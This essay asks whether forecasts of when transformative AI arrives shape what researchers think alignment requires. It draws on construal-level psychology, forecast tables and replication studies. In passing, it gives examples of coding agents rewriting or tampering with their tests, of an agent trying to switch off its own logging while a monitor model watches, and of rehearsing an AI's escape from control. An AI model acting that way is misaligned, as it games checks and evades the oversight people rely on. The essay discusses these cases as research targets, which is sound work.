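# How the expected date of transformative AI shapes what people think alignment requires

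## The question: timelines, alignment work and psychological distance

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers, users or humanity intend. People in the field disagree about what that requires. They also disagree, by decades, about when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. How far off they think it is may affect what they think alignment requires.

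Suppose two researchers are asked in December 2026 what alignment requires. One gives transformative AI an even chance of arriving within three years, the other within twenty. The first talks about catching a model that cheats on its tests, and about who reads the logs when thousands of copies of it are working inside a company. The second wants to know whose idea of a good outcome such a system would serve, and who has the standing to choose. Their answers don't contradict each other, but they would hire different people, and each might think the other had missed the problem.

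The exchange is invented, and real researchers may not divide this way. If they do, the cause could be that people imagine a near event differently from a distant one. Researchers could also picture the event the same way but choose different work because they expect to have different amounts of time. Or the choice of work may have come first, as when someone who enjoys building monitoring tools takes a job building them and then picks up their colleagues' forecasts.

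### From whose values to which test

Value-level questions are about ends. For example, if a patient, the patient's family and an insurer want different things from a hospital's AI system, somebody must decide whose wishes it acts on. Or if a user asks an assistant for a crash diet, a designer must decide whether the AI should aim to do what the user asks or what the user would ask for after thinking it over.

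Implementation-level questions are about means. A tester can give a coding agent a task that it could pass by rewriting the tests, and count how often it does. A researcher working on training methods might ask whether rewarding a model for answers that human raters like also teaches it to flatter them, and whether different instructions to the raters would help. An engineer working on monitoring might have a second model read an agent's actions and alert a person when the agent tries to switch off its own logging, and want to know how many attempts the second model misses.

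Much of the field lies between questions about ends and questions about means. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from 2016, named five technical problems, including reward hacking (a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted) and scalable oversight (people supervise work that they cannot fully check). Solving either requires some view of what the designers wanted. The distinction between ends and means is also separate from the one between abstract and concrete. For example, a theorem about when an agent would let people switch it off is highly abstract but still about means. If researchers who expect a late transition prefer theory, that alone will not show that they think more about values.

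The meaning of "alignment" has varied. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) described the value alignment problem as how to specify goals for autonomous agents that are compatible with human values, which emphasises ends. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), researchers now often treat alignment as a formal property to verify, and use benchmarks and adversarial tests in place of normative criteria. This shift from ends towards means happened as forecasts shortened, but the arrival of general-purpose language models could also explain it, since there were none to test in 2017. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that research built on experiments with AI systems, or at least motivated by their results, has come to dominate the field. Researchers can run those experiments as easily if their median forecast for transformative AI is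 twenty years away as if it is three.

### What a timeline is, and what it is a timeline to

A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the date of the transition. People usually quote its median, the date by which they think the transition is as likely as not to have happened. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that a single year summarises such a distribution badly, and his own forecast illustrates this. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gave a median of 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. He gave the same median in a July interview, summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), and treated the date as the deadline for alignment.

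Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for expecting advanced AI early. In the distribution that Ord reproduced in March, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

That forecast is already out of date. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and the AI Futures Project revised its numbers within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. They put the chance that AI will dominate top experts in nearly everything before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Kokotajlo's 2030 date was for this same event. Kokotajlo is one of the authors and, by their account, has been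 the most bullish of them, so Kokotajlo's median has probably moved into 2027.

Others responded to the same report more cautiously. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting, though he still called a plan that assumes there is time beyond 2027 a bad plan (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointed out that people with long timelines usually dispute the step from automating AI research to matching experts in all other fields, where data may be slow to collect. METR's findings concern only AI research, so they don't address that step.

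The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of a standing panel, gives much later dates. The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and defined it fairly carefully.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead |
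| Kokotajlo, in Ord, March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% likely before 2100; if so, median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065 |
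| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

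Part of the spread comes from the definitions, so two people who agree about the course of events could still name dates ten years apart. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, be fairly cheap, and convince a majority of the panel, and each condition makes the date later. The AI Futures Project's forecasts tend toward earlier dates. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that they describe what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or a law that slowed development would not prove them wrong.

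Differences in definition do not explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050, though, and the late dates deserve some suspicion. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) had done worse. The panel's superforecasters gave a median of 2047, near the late end of the range.

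For alignment, the relevant date is the last one on which alignment work can still change the outcome, and hardly anyone forecasts it directly. It is close to what Mowshowitz lists as the point of no return, and differs from the date when a system first has some capability or when that capability affects the economy.

### The hypothesis and its two parts

Construal-level theory, from psychology, gives a reason to expect the two imagined researchers to talk past each other. In the version set out in *Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003), the theory holds that people represent distant events by a few abstract features that convey their essence, and near events by more concrete and incidental detail. Applied to alignment, it suggests the hypothesis that the sooner people expect the transition, the more they reason about what is feasible (which methods would work, on which model, by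 when) and the less about values (what the AI is for and whose interests it should serve).

Stated this way, the hypothesis covers two claims that a researcher might make. "We should build monitoring first" is a priority claim, which concerns the order of work. "Good monitoring would be enough" is a requirement claim, which concerns what people would have to achieve for alignment to succeed. A three-year deadline is a good reason to start with monitoring, but it gives no reason to think that monitoring would be enough.

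Differences over priorities are therefore easy to explain without any psychology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the simplest reason, which is that safety research on current machine learning methods is more likely to apply to transformative AI if that AI comes soon. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates "anytime" mitigations, which a developer can apply whenever it needs them, from foundational work that may take many years but could bring greater safety benefits. It concludes that developers need an anytime approach in place because AGI before the end of the decade is plausible. This is almost purely a claim about priorities, since the deadline changes which work comes first but not how valuable the foundational work might be.

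Claims about what alignment requires are the better place to look for an effect of how people picture the arrival of transformative AI, because time pressure shouldn't change them. Evidence also constrains these claims so little that people's habits of thought may influence them more. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds little scientific consensus on how difficult alignment is, and quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible.

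Even so, a difference over requirements would not show that psychological distance is the cause, because the two researchers may have different systems in mind. Someone who expects the transition in three years is thinking of a descendant of today's language models, but someone who expects it in twenty cannot assume that. Wiblin reports a contrast that Ord draws between two pictures of AI development. In the older picture, a single program rewrites its own code and quickly moves beyond human control, so its makers would have to specify human values perfectly before they started it. In the gradual version that Ord sees today, people can stay involved and correct the system as it develops. The requirements differ because the processes differ, which needs no psychological explanation. The two researchers may also define success differently. The one with three years may count it as success if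 people can still correct their mistakes afterwards, while the one with twenty may hold out for a system that people could safely leave alone. A fair comparison would have to hold both the system and the standard of success fixed, and then test whether the expected date still makes a difference.

It is also hard to say which date a person has in mind. Ord's median is twelve years away, but he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Someone with that distribution might spend every working day on the early scenario, as insurance. If the theory is right, the scenario they work on should shape their thinking, and their median would be a poor guide to which scenario that is.

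### What could count as evidence

Experiments can randomly assign people to think about a near or a distant event, so that differences between the kinds of people who hold different timelines don't confound the results. However, the participants are seldom alignment researchers, and a result about holidays or exams may not apply to people who think about AI professionally. Surveys can reach alignment researchers, but they record timelines and preferences at one moment, when either could have caused the other. Written plans and research agendas show what people commit to, but they also reflect who employs the writers and what funders will pay for. Better evidence would be the same people changing their agendas as their own forecasts shorten, though the AI models they work with change over the same years. Timelines can also affect strategy through practical planning alone. Forethought's *Short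 Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) takes it as given that different strategies make sense under short and long timelines. Only a difference larger than practical planning predicts, or of another kind, would point to psychology.

The expected date is also distinct from psychological distance, which is how far something seems from oneself, here and now. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which personalised AI simulations made long-term policy risks feel closer than an expert-written vignette did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on attitudes was less reliable, so making a risk feel closer may not change what people think about it. Likewise, a researcher could calculate a median of three years until transformative AI and still feel that it is remote.

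*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) observed that discussions of near-term and long-term AI research had not explored why researchers' priorities differ, and suggested beliefs about the pace of AI progress as one likely cause. The psychological part of that question is still open, because no known study measures both how abstractly alignment researchers think about the transition to transformative AI and which alignment work they favour.

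*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) is the closest existing work. It reports a survey of about 125 alignment researchers that covered personality, moral outlook, whether respondents expected AGI within five years, how promising they found various lines of research, and how steeply they discounted future rewards. Respondents who discounted more steeply tended to support theoretical work more (r = 0.19). Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop suggest that people who discount the future heavily feel less urgency about alignment and so have more patience with theory. However, the correlation accounts for under 4% of the variation and comes from an exploratory data set with many possible comparisons. Preferring money now to money later is also different from picturing the future in a particular way. The raw data are public, so anyone could check whether respondents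 who expected AGI soon favoured different research, but not how those respondents pictured AGI.

A study that could answer this question would need a measure of construal, each researcher's full timeline, and separate ratings of how important and how tractable each line of work is. *Expert Survey* (2025) has already collected both kinds of rating for 105 areas of technical research. Researchers would also have to be asked what work would be enough for a named system to meet a stated standard of success, separately from what work should come first.

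## The theory: why distance should favour values over feasibility

To measure how abstractly a researcher pictures the transition, we first need an account of what makes one picture more abstract than another. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began developing one in 1998 with experiments on near and distant decisions, and by 2003 they had a general theory of how people think about future events. Trope and Liberman's *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010) extended that theory from time to every kind of psychological distance.

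### Distance and abstraction

An event can be psychologically distant in time, in space, or socially, as when it happens to a stranger rather than a friend. It can also be distant because it is unlikely, which Trope and Liberman call hypotheticality. The same event can be near for one person and distant for another. Transformative AI is distant in all four ways for a civil servant in Lisbon who gives it a one in ten chance this century, and near in all four for an engineer in San Francisco who expects to help build it next year.

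According to the theory, the four distances have a common meaning, so distance of one kind suggests distance of the others. The 2010 paper describes an experiment in which people expected a rare feline blood type to turn up in faraway cats and a common one in nearby cats. By the same reasoning, a person who comes to doubt that the transition will happen might also start to picture it happening later.

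Construal is the mental picture of the event itself. A high-level construal keeps a few essential features, and a low-level construal includes the details and the setting. Trope and Liberman offer two ways to distinguish high-level features from low-level ones. First, changing a high-level feature changes the event more. Replacing the speaker, for example, changes a guest lecture more than moving it to another room. Second, the importance of low-level features depends on high-level ones. Few people care where a lecture is held unless the topic interests them, but the topic matters regardless of the location.

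A high-level description of an action says why it is done, and a low-level description says how. Locking a door is securing the house at the high level and putting a key in the lock at the low level. In the 1998 experiment, people chose the "why" description more often for actions set next year than for actions set tomorrow. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) repeated that study and others in *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction* and found only limited evidence for the theory. An alignment researcher's work can also be described at both levels. Having a second model read an agent's logs is keeping people able to stop the agent at the high level and deciding how many of the agent's actions to sample at the low level.

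Abstraction also adds interpretation. Liberman, Sagristano and Trope (2002) explain in *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal* that a concrete act allows several abstract readings. A wave of the hand can be friendly or threatening, and whoever settles on one reading drops or reinterprets the details that don't fit. If a coding agent edits the tests it was supposed to pass, one observer may see deception and another an instruction taken too literally. Those readings lead to different views of what alignment requires. People who expect the transition to be far off should therefore picture it more simply and coherently, but also commit more firmly to a single interpretation.

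### Why distance would make people think abstractly

In 2003 Trope and Liberman proposed that people think abstractly about distant events out of habit. People usually know few details about such events and can put off deciding, so they start with general goals and deal with the details later. After enough repetition, distance alone makes them think abstractly, even when they know the details and the decision is final. Trope and Liberman called this explanation speculative.

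By 2010 they had also argued that the habit would be useful because purposes and essential features change less over distance than details do. Someone who plans to email a friend next month will probably still want to contact the friend then, but the email will fail if the internet connection is down that day. In alignment, the goal of keeping AI systems correctable makes sense for both 2029 and 2046, but a method that relies on reading the reasoning today's models write out before they answer will help only if later systems still write out theirs. A researcher who expects the transition in twenty years therefore has good reason to keep the goal and leave the method open.

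None of that is a bias. The theory is distinctive in claiming that people overgeneralise the habit, and keep thinking abstractly about distant events even when they know as much about them as about near ones. That is another reason to compare only researchers who have the same AI system in mind.

The theory also predicts errors in both directions. According to Trope and Liberman, people give too little weight to details when deciding about the distant future, and too little weight to purposes when deciding about the near future. People with short timelines may therefore build a very good monitor while neglecting what they want it to protect, so the theory doesn't support the idea that they are simply more realistic.

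Thinking abstractly about an event may also make it seem further away. In experiments that the 2010 paper cites, people who thought about why they would do something placed it further in the future than people who thought about how. If philosophers who work on whose values an AI should follow turn out to have long timelines, years of thinking about abstract questions may have made transformative AI seem further away to them.

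### How a ranking could reverse

Desirability is the value of an action's goal (the "why"), and feasibility is how easy or hard the goal is to reach (the "how"). Feasibility is subordinate to desirability. For example, people want to know about a band however hard the concert tickets are to get, but they want to know how hard the tickets are to get mainly if they like the band. If the theory is right, people therefore give more weight to desirability and less to feasibility when the goal is further off in time.

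A simple formula shows what this would do to a choice between two alignment projects. Let D be a project's desirability and F its feasibility, each scored from 0 to 10, and let w be the weight on desirability:

value = w × D + (1 − w) × F

The theory predicts only that the weight w rises with distance. The weights used below (0.3 for a near event and 0.7 for a distant one) and the scores are invented for illustration.

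| Project | Desirability | Feasibility | Value if near (w = 0.3) | Value if distant (w = 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work out whose wishes an AI system should follow when the people it serves disagree | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Build a monitor that catches coding agents tampering with their tests | 5 | 8 | 7.1 | 5.9 |

The monitor ranks higher if the transition is near, and the work on conflicting wishes ranks higher if the transition is distant, even though nobody has changed their mind about how good or difficult either project is. With these scores, the order flips when w passes 5/9, or about 0.56. If one project were both better and easier, no change in the weights could reverse the order.

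Ordinary time discounting, in which people value rewards less the later they come, would not produce this pattern. If both projects pay off at the same date, discounting shrinks both values by the same proportion and does not change their ranking. In the table, the monitor loses value with distance, but the other project gains value. Trope and Liberman call such a gain time augmentation and expect it wherever an option's purpose is more attractive than its details.

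Extra time could also reverse the ranking without any psychological effect. Twenty years of work might raise the first project's feasibility from 3 to 7, and its value would then be 7.6 even with the near weights, which is higher than the monitor's. To separate the two explanations, Liberman and Trope gave students in one of the 1998 studies a week to complete an assignment, whether it began immediately or nine weeks later. For alignment researchers, however, a later date nearly always means more time to work.

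Trope and Liberman extend the idea to gambles, where the size of the prize is the high-level feature and the chance of winning is the low-level one. Standard expected utility theory multiplies the two, and the date of the draw doesn't change their relative weight. Construal-level theory predicts that people will prefer a likely small prize when the draw is soon and an unlikely large one when it is far off. Applied to research, this would mean that people with long timelines favour ambitious programmes with a small chance of success, even if they have no more time to complete them than people with short timelines.

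The results on lectures and gambles are hard to apply to alignment because what counts as high-level depends on a person's goal. Trope and Liberman point out that the jokes in a film are essential to someone who wants cheering up and incidental to someone who wants to learn about the topic. An engineer who wants to find a monitoring method that works may see its error rate as essential, in which case distance should make the error rate count for more. The prediction that long timelines favour value-level questions therefore also assumes that researchers treat the purpose of AI as primary and the workings of a method as secondary. That may be true of people who come to AI from ethics or politics, but I would not assume it of engineers.

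### Values as guides for the distant future

Values such as equality or independence are more abstract than any particular goal because they apply across very different situations. Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues therefore predicted in *When values matter* (2009) that people's values would shape their plans for the distant future more than their plans for the near future, where convenience and other practical matters would count for more. Someone who cares about helping others should be more willing than most to volunteer next year, but whether they volunteer this Saturday should depend more on whether they are free.

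The theory is that people's plans follow their values more closely when the plans are for the distant future, so someone who values power should make more power-seeking plans for that future. It does not imply that people become more ethical or agree more when they think ahead. Trope and Liberman also expect distance to make conflicts over values harder to settle and conflicts over minor interests easier to settle. Researchers with long timelines should therefore disagree more sharply about whose interests AI ought to serve, and researchers with short timelines should argue more about methods. This prediction is more specific than the general one that long timelines make people think about values, and it would be harder to explain by how much time people have.

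Trope and Liberman infer that people who see their values as their true selves, and expect to act on them later, may keep planning hiking trips or evenings with art books and never get to them. A researcher could likewise treat the question of what AI is for as the most important one, yet keep putting it off until a calmer year.

### Hanson's near mode and far mode

Many people who write about AI know construal-level theory through the economist Robin Hanson. He posted about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2008, during a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about whether a self-improving AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. The post's list of contrasts spread well beyond the blog, and Miessler (2010) reposted it in *Abstract/Distant Future Bias*. The list groups here, now, me and us with concrete detail and "feasible safe acts" on the near side.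 It groups there, then and them with abstract features, "desirable risk-taking acts" and "confident predictions" on the far side.

Nearly all of the list, including overconfidence, comes from the psychologists. Trope and Liberman argue that people usually lose confidence in a forecast because of incidental details, so people who leave those details out when they think about next year may be more confident about it than about tomorrow. They report experiments on this. Hanson's names for the two sides, near mode and far mode, make them sound like separate states, although the difference is one of degree and Hanson allows for mixtures.

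Hanson argues in *Near-Far Summary* that because people are more idealistic in far mode, their ideals come to favour and admire far things over near ones. This goes further than the psychologists, who tested whether values guide distant plans but not whether distance has shaped the ideals themselves. In *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals*, Hanson discusses older studies in which values failed to predict behaviour, including one on theology students on their way to give a talk, and asks in what sense, if any, people who behave like this are mistaken about what they want. Trope and Liberman describe the shift in weights but do not say which weights reveal what a person really wants.

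The largest addition is a motive for being idealistic about the distant future. *of two minds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays Hanson's argument that a social mind has to make both good decisions and a good impression, and that keeping a separate mind for each would take too many resources. Instead, one mind can use abstract thoughts about distant matters to make a good impression, since they seldom lead to action, and detailed thoughts about near matters to make decisions. On this view, people are idealistic partly because it makes them look good and requires little of them.

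Trope and Liberman's theory includes no such motive, and they did not test for one. One of their predictions even seems to count against it. They expect people to adjust their opinion of a policy towards that of whoever they are talking to when the policy is about to take effect, and to follow their own ideology when it is a year away. If distant opinions served to impress others, one might expect people to adjust those more. Hanson could answer that an ideology is itself a display, aimed at a larger audience than one conversation partner. A simpler explanation of why near and distant thoughts conflict is that checking every belief against every other would take too much effort. An experiment could help to decide between these explanations by asking people about near and distant events both in public and in private, since only Hanson's account implies that an audience matters more for the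 distant ones.

The difference matters considerably for alignment. If Hanson is right, what researchers say about the values of an AI system in 2046 is partly a way of showing that they are decent people, so anonymous surveys should get different answers from signed essays. If the psychologists' explanation is enough on its own, researchers' answers could be abstract but sincere.

Hanson also used the idea against plans that lack detail. In *Beware Commitment*, he objects to a vision statement that promises "no mistakes", because anyone who tried to implement it would have to add many consequential details. Hanson argues that only someone thinking in a very far mode could imagine otherwise. The same objection applies to any proposal that an AI should simply do what humanity would want on reflection.

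People who discussed AI risk then adopted the vocabulary. LessWrong Wiki's *Near/far thinking* collects Hanson's posts on it and others' replies. *Near Mode*, an index to the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, lists four appearances of the term between July 2023 and January 2026. One concerns thinking in near mode about future intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves AI. In another, a near-mode test of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined utopia is whether one can tell a story set in it. In this usage, near mode has become something a writer can adopt on purpose, by picturing a distant event in as much detail as a near one. If people can do that at will, their timelines will be a weaker guide to how they think.

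### How far is far

Trope and Liberman never say where the distant future begins. Most of their experiments compare tomorrow or next week with a date between a few weeks and a year away. By that standard, a transition in three years and one in twenty are both distant. Their rule that people think more abstractly about more distant events still implies some difference between the two, but not how large it is.

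The 2010 paper suggests that psychological distance may grow with the logarithm of actual distance, so that equal ratios of time feel like equal steps. Going from one day to one year multiplies the delay by 365, which has a natural logarithm of 5.9. Going from three years to twenty multiplies it by 6.7, which has a natural logarithm of 1.9. By this rough calculation, the psychological gap between the two researchers' timelines would be about a third as large as the gap between tomorrow and next year. If psychological distance grew in proportion to actual time, the gap between the timelines would instead be seventeen times as large as the gap between tomorrow and next year. If it grows logarithmically, any effect that is small in the laboratory should be even smaller between a three-year and a twenty-year timeline.

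Choices about money fit the logarithmic version better. Maglio, Trope and Liberman (2012) give the example of someone who prefers $5 now to $10 tomorrow but would wait the extra day if both payments were a year off. A fixed stretch of time matters less the further away it starts. Trope and Liberman suggest that the same may hold across different kinds of distance, so a change of date would matter less for something already remote in another way. If so, moving the forecast from 2046 to 2029 might change how the engineer thinks about the transition, but it would hardly affect the Lisbon civil servant, who doubts that the transition will come at all.

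It is also unclear whether the engineer's much greater knowledge of how AI systems work helps. If the link between distance and abstraction is an overgeneralised habit, knowing the details should not be enough to break it. Some training in a field does not seem to protect people either. In one study, advanced psychology students were more confident of replicating a classic finding when the replication was a year away than when it was the next day. But Trope and Liberman think that people can learn to counteract the habit. Practice exams and simulated interviews make people respond to a distant event as if it were near, and alignment researchers do something similar when they write month-by-month scenarios or rehearse an AI system's escape from its developers' control. Nobody knows the details of a system built in 2046, so a researcher with a twenty-year timeline who does this will probably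 take the details from today's models, and may end up reasoning much like someone who expects the transition in three years.

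## Experiments and text studies on whether distance makes thinking more abstract

Construal-level theory can help explain disagreements about alignment only if people picture more distant events more abstractly. Psychologists have tested this since 1998, mostly by asking students about everyday chores. The first experiment found a large effect, but the largest experiment, published in a journal in 2026, found an effect close to zero.

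### The Behavior Identification Form

The usual measure of abstraction is the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday actions and offers two descriptions of each, one of the means and one of the purpose. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". A person's score is the number of times they choose the purpose.

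To test the effect of distance in time, researchers ask one group to imagine doing these things soon and another to imagine doing them much later, then compare the average scores. The form's contrast between means and purposes is fairly similar to the difference between implementation-level and value-level questions about AI, but its purposes are everyday ones. Someone who describes brushing their teeth as preventing tooth decay has thought about what brushing is for, but has not had to weigh one value against another.

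Researchers report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations. A more familiar measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the distant group has a more abstract score than a randomly chosen person from the other group. With no effect, that chance is 50%. The percentages below are calculated from d, assuming bell-shaped scores with the same spread in both groups and counting a tie as half a win.

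### Large effects from small samples

Liberman and Trope's 1998 experiment compared actions set tomorrow with actions set next year and had only 32 participants. The psychologists left out six actions, including joining the army and chopping down a tree, that they thought did not suit the group. The "next year" group chose an action's purpose as its description more often (d = 0.92). A random member of that group had about a 74% chance of scoring more abstractly than a random member of the "tomorrow" group.

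With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.66, so the effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. In a study of 32 people, a difference has to be larger than about 0.7 to be statistically significant. If journals mainly publish significant results, the small studies they publish will show large effects even if the true effect is tiny.

Other studies fit that pattern. *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, lists earlier experiments that used the form and varied some kind of distance. The effect was 0.84 for likelihood (26 people), 0.68 for similarity between people (34) and 0.54 for place (68). A dissertation with 150 participants found 0.34 for time. The largest study listed, which Bar-Anan ran in 2009 with 897 participants, found −0.18 (interval −0.32 to −0.05). Its participants chose slightly fewer purposes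 for the distant future, and the figure comparable to the earlier 74% is 45%. Bar-Anan put the data online but did not publish the study.

Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, pooled 267 experiments from 106 papers, some on abstraction itself and some on its supposed consequences for judgements and behaviour. They concluded that the effect was reliable and of medium size. For distance in time, they estimated a d of 0.49, which means that a random participant in the distant condition would differ in the predicted direction from a random participant in the near condition about 64% of the time. Across all four kinds of distance, the effect was much larger in laboratory studies (0.51) than in online ones (0.15).

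One of their comparisons bears directly on timelines. The effect of time seemed stronger when the dates were further apart, and also when the nearer date was already some way off, such as two weeks instead of one day. If psychological distance grew with the logarithm of time, moving the nearer date further away should have weakened the effect. The finding therefore gives some hope of detecting a difference between three-year and twenty-year timelines, which would be very small if the logarithmic account were right. But it comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways, and any problems with the published literature affect it too.

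The 2015 meta-analysis may have seriously overestimated the effect. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of 15 psychology topics with both a meta-analysis and a large multi-lab replication. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were nearly three times as large as those in the replications, most likely because of selective publication. Ledgerwood worked on both the 2015 meta-analysis and the later experiment, and the later paper describes the earlier estimate as probably too high.

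In a 2024 preprint, Maier and five co-authors reanalysed the 2015 data using robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which is designed to correct for such selection. The method fits many statistical models that differ in whether they include a real effect and whether they include a bias toward publishing significant findings. It then averages the models, giving more weight to those that explain the data better. The corrected estimate of distance's effect on abstraction was near zero.

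Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a blog post about the method behind that number, argues that the method can shrink a real effect. Its starting assumptions about the size of the effect pull the estimate towards zero, and averaging in models that assume no effect pulls it further. An estimate near zero is therefore not enough to show that there is no effect. Maier and co-authors also found, independently of this averaging, that the studies reported positive results far more often than studies with such low statistical power should.

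Four years before the large replication came out, the Replication Index blog post *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) argued that the literature offered no credible evidence for the effect, despite its many significant results, and that it needed a significance threshold of .001 to keep the risk of false positives low.

### Two preregistered tests

Better statistical methods could not settle the matter, because nobody knows exactly which results went unpublished. New experiments with larger samples and analysis plans fixed in advance could do more. In 2021 Sánchez and colleagues reported one with 520 students at the University of California, Davis, 485 of whom remained after the researchers applied exclusions specified beforehand. Each student picked out the date one day or one year ahead, spent a minute imagining their life at that time, and filled in the form.

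Students who imagined the following year chose an average of 13.9 purposes out of 25, compared with 12.6 for those who imagined the following day. The effect was 0.28 (interval 0.10 to 0.46), or 58%. Showing the form on one screen or several made no difference. This is probably the best single result for the theory, although the same lab's pilot studies were inconsistent.

The two groups may also have imagined different circumstances, much as researchers with different timelines may imagine different AI systems. The share who described growing a garden as getting fresh vegetables was 35% for the next day and 50% for the next year, perhaps because a student with no garden now might hope to have one within a year.

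Calderon and colleagues ran a much larger test, with usable data from 11,775 people (median age 20) collected by 78 labs in 27 countries and regions. Their study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers examined the plan before data collection began, and they also registered their analysis code in advance. The survey software randomly assigned each person to one of four experiments, on time, place, social distance or likelihood, and then to a near or distant version.

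The experiment on time used Liberman and Trope's original materials and followed them closely, except that it used a computer form instead of a paper one and dropped an earlier task in which people described activities in their own words. Of the 2,941 participants, those asked about next year chose an average of 9.41 purposes out of 19, and those asked about tomorrow chose 9.09. The difference is 0.32 answers (interval 0.01 to 0.63), an effect size of 0.08 (interval 0.003 to 0.16). A random person in the next-year group therefore had about a 52% chance of scoring more abstractly than a random person in the tomorrow group.

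| Evidence on distance in time | Participants | Effect size d (95% interval) | Chance that the "distant" person scores more abstractly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberman and Trope, 1998 | 32 | 0.92 (0.18 to 1.66) | 74% |
| Bar-Anan, 2009 | 897 | −0.18 (−0.32 to −0.05) | 45% |
| Soderberg and colleagues, 2015 | Pooled studies, various measures | 0.49 | 64% |
| Sánchez and colleagues, 2021 | 485 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.46) | 58% |
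| Calderon and colleagues, 2026 | 2,941 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 52% |

The pooled estimate of 2015 is about six times the multi-lab result, wider than the usual threefold gap. A rough average of the three large experiments, weighted by precision, is about 0.05, with an interval that includes zero. This average isn't very reliable, because the results differ by more than chance would explain. Sánchez's result and the multi-lab one can both be right, since Calderon and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new lab would probably lie between −0.13 and 0.29, a range that just includes Sánchez's 0.28.

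Earlier experiments on distance and abstraction were typically too small to detect an effect of 0.08. The median experiment had 70 participants, and the median chance of detecting such an effect was about 5%, no higher than the false-positive rate. Researchers would need about 4,900 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

If psychological distance grows logarithmically, the effect of a twenty-year timeline compared with a three-year one would be only about a third as large, or 0.03. A study would need more than 40,000 alignment researchers to detect it, far more than the field has. If the effect on abstraction is this small, a visible difference between people with short and long timelines almost certainly has another cause.

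### Did the participants feel the distance?

Calderon and colleagues asked people from the other three experiments how close or distant something felt if it was taking place tomorrow or next year. The answers differed by 0.98 standard deviations. The dates clearly felt different, so a lack of felt distance probably doesn't explain the tiny effect on abstraction. The felt gap also varied between labs, but labs with a wider gap did not find larger effects.

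Participants who ignored the instructions might also have diluted a larger effect. At the end, the survey asked when the actions were supposed to take place, and 632 of the 2,941 participants (21.5%) chose the wrong answer from six options. Removing them did not increase the estimate, which stayed at 0.08, although with fewer people the interval now included zero (−0.004 to 0.17).

The results for individual actions were also unexpected for a theory about a general habit of mind. When people imagined the 19 actions happening next year, their focus shifted towards the purpose for five, towards the means for another five, and showed no clear change for the other nine.

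### When the purpose sounds nicer

Before data collection, a reviewer pointed out that the form's abstract descriptions tend to sound better than its concrete ones. For example, "securing the house" sounds more responsible than "putting a key in the lock." When Calderon and colleagues asked a separate group to compare the descriptions, the group judged the abstract ones more positive by 0.75 standard deviations. Someone could therefore get a high score by choosing the more positive descriptions, without thinking abstractly.

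This flaw seems to have hidden part of the effect of distance in time. The difference between tomorrow and next year was smaller for actions whose purpose sounded much better than the means. For an action whose two descriptions sounded equally good, the estimated effect was 0.12 (interval 0.06 to 0.19), or 53%. That is somewhat stronger evidence that the effect exists, but the effect is still very small.

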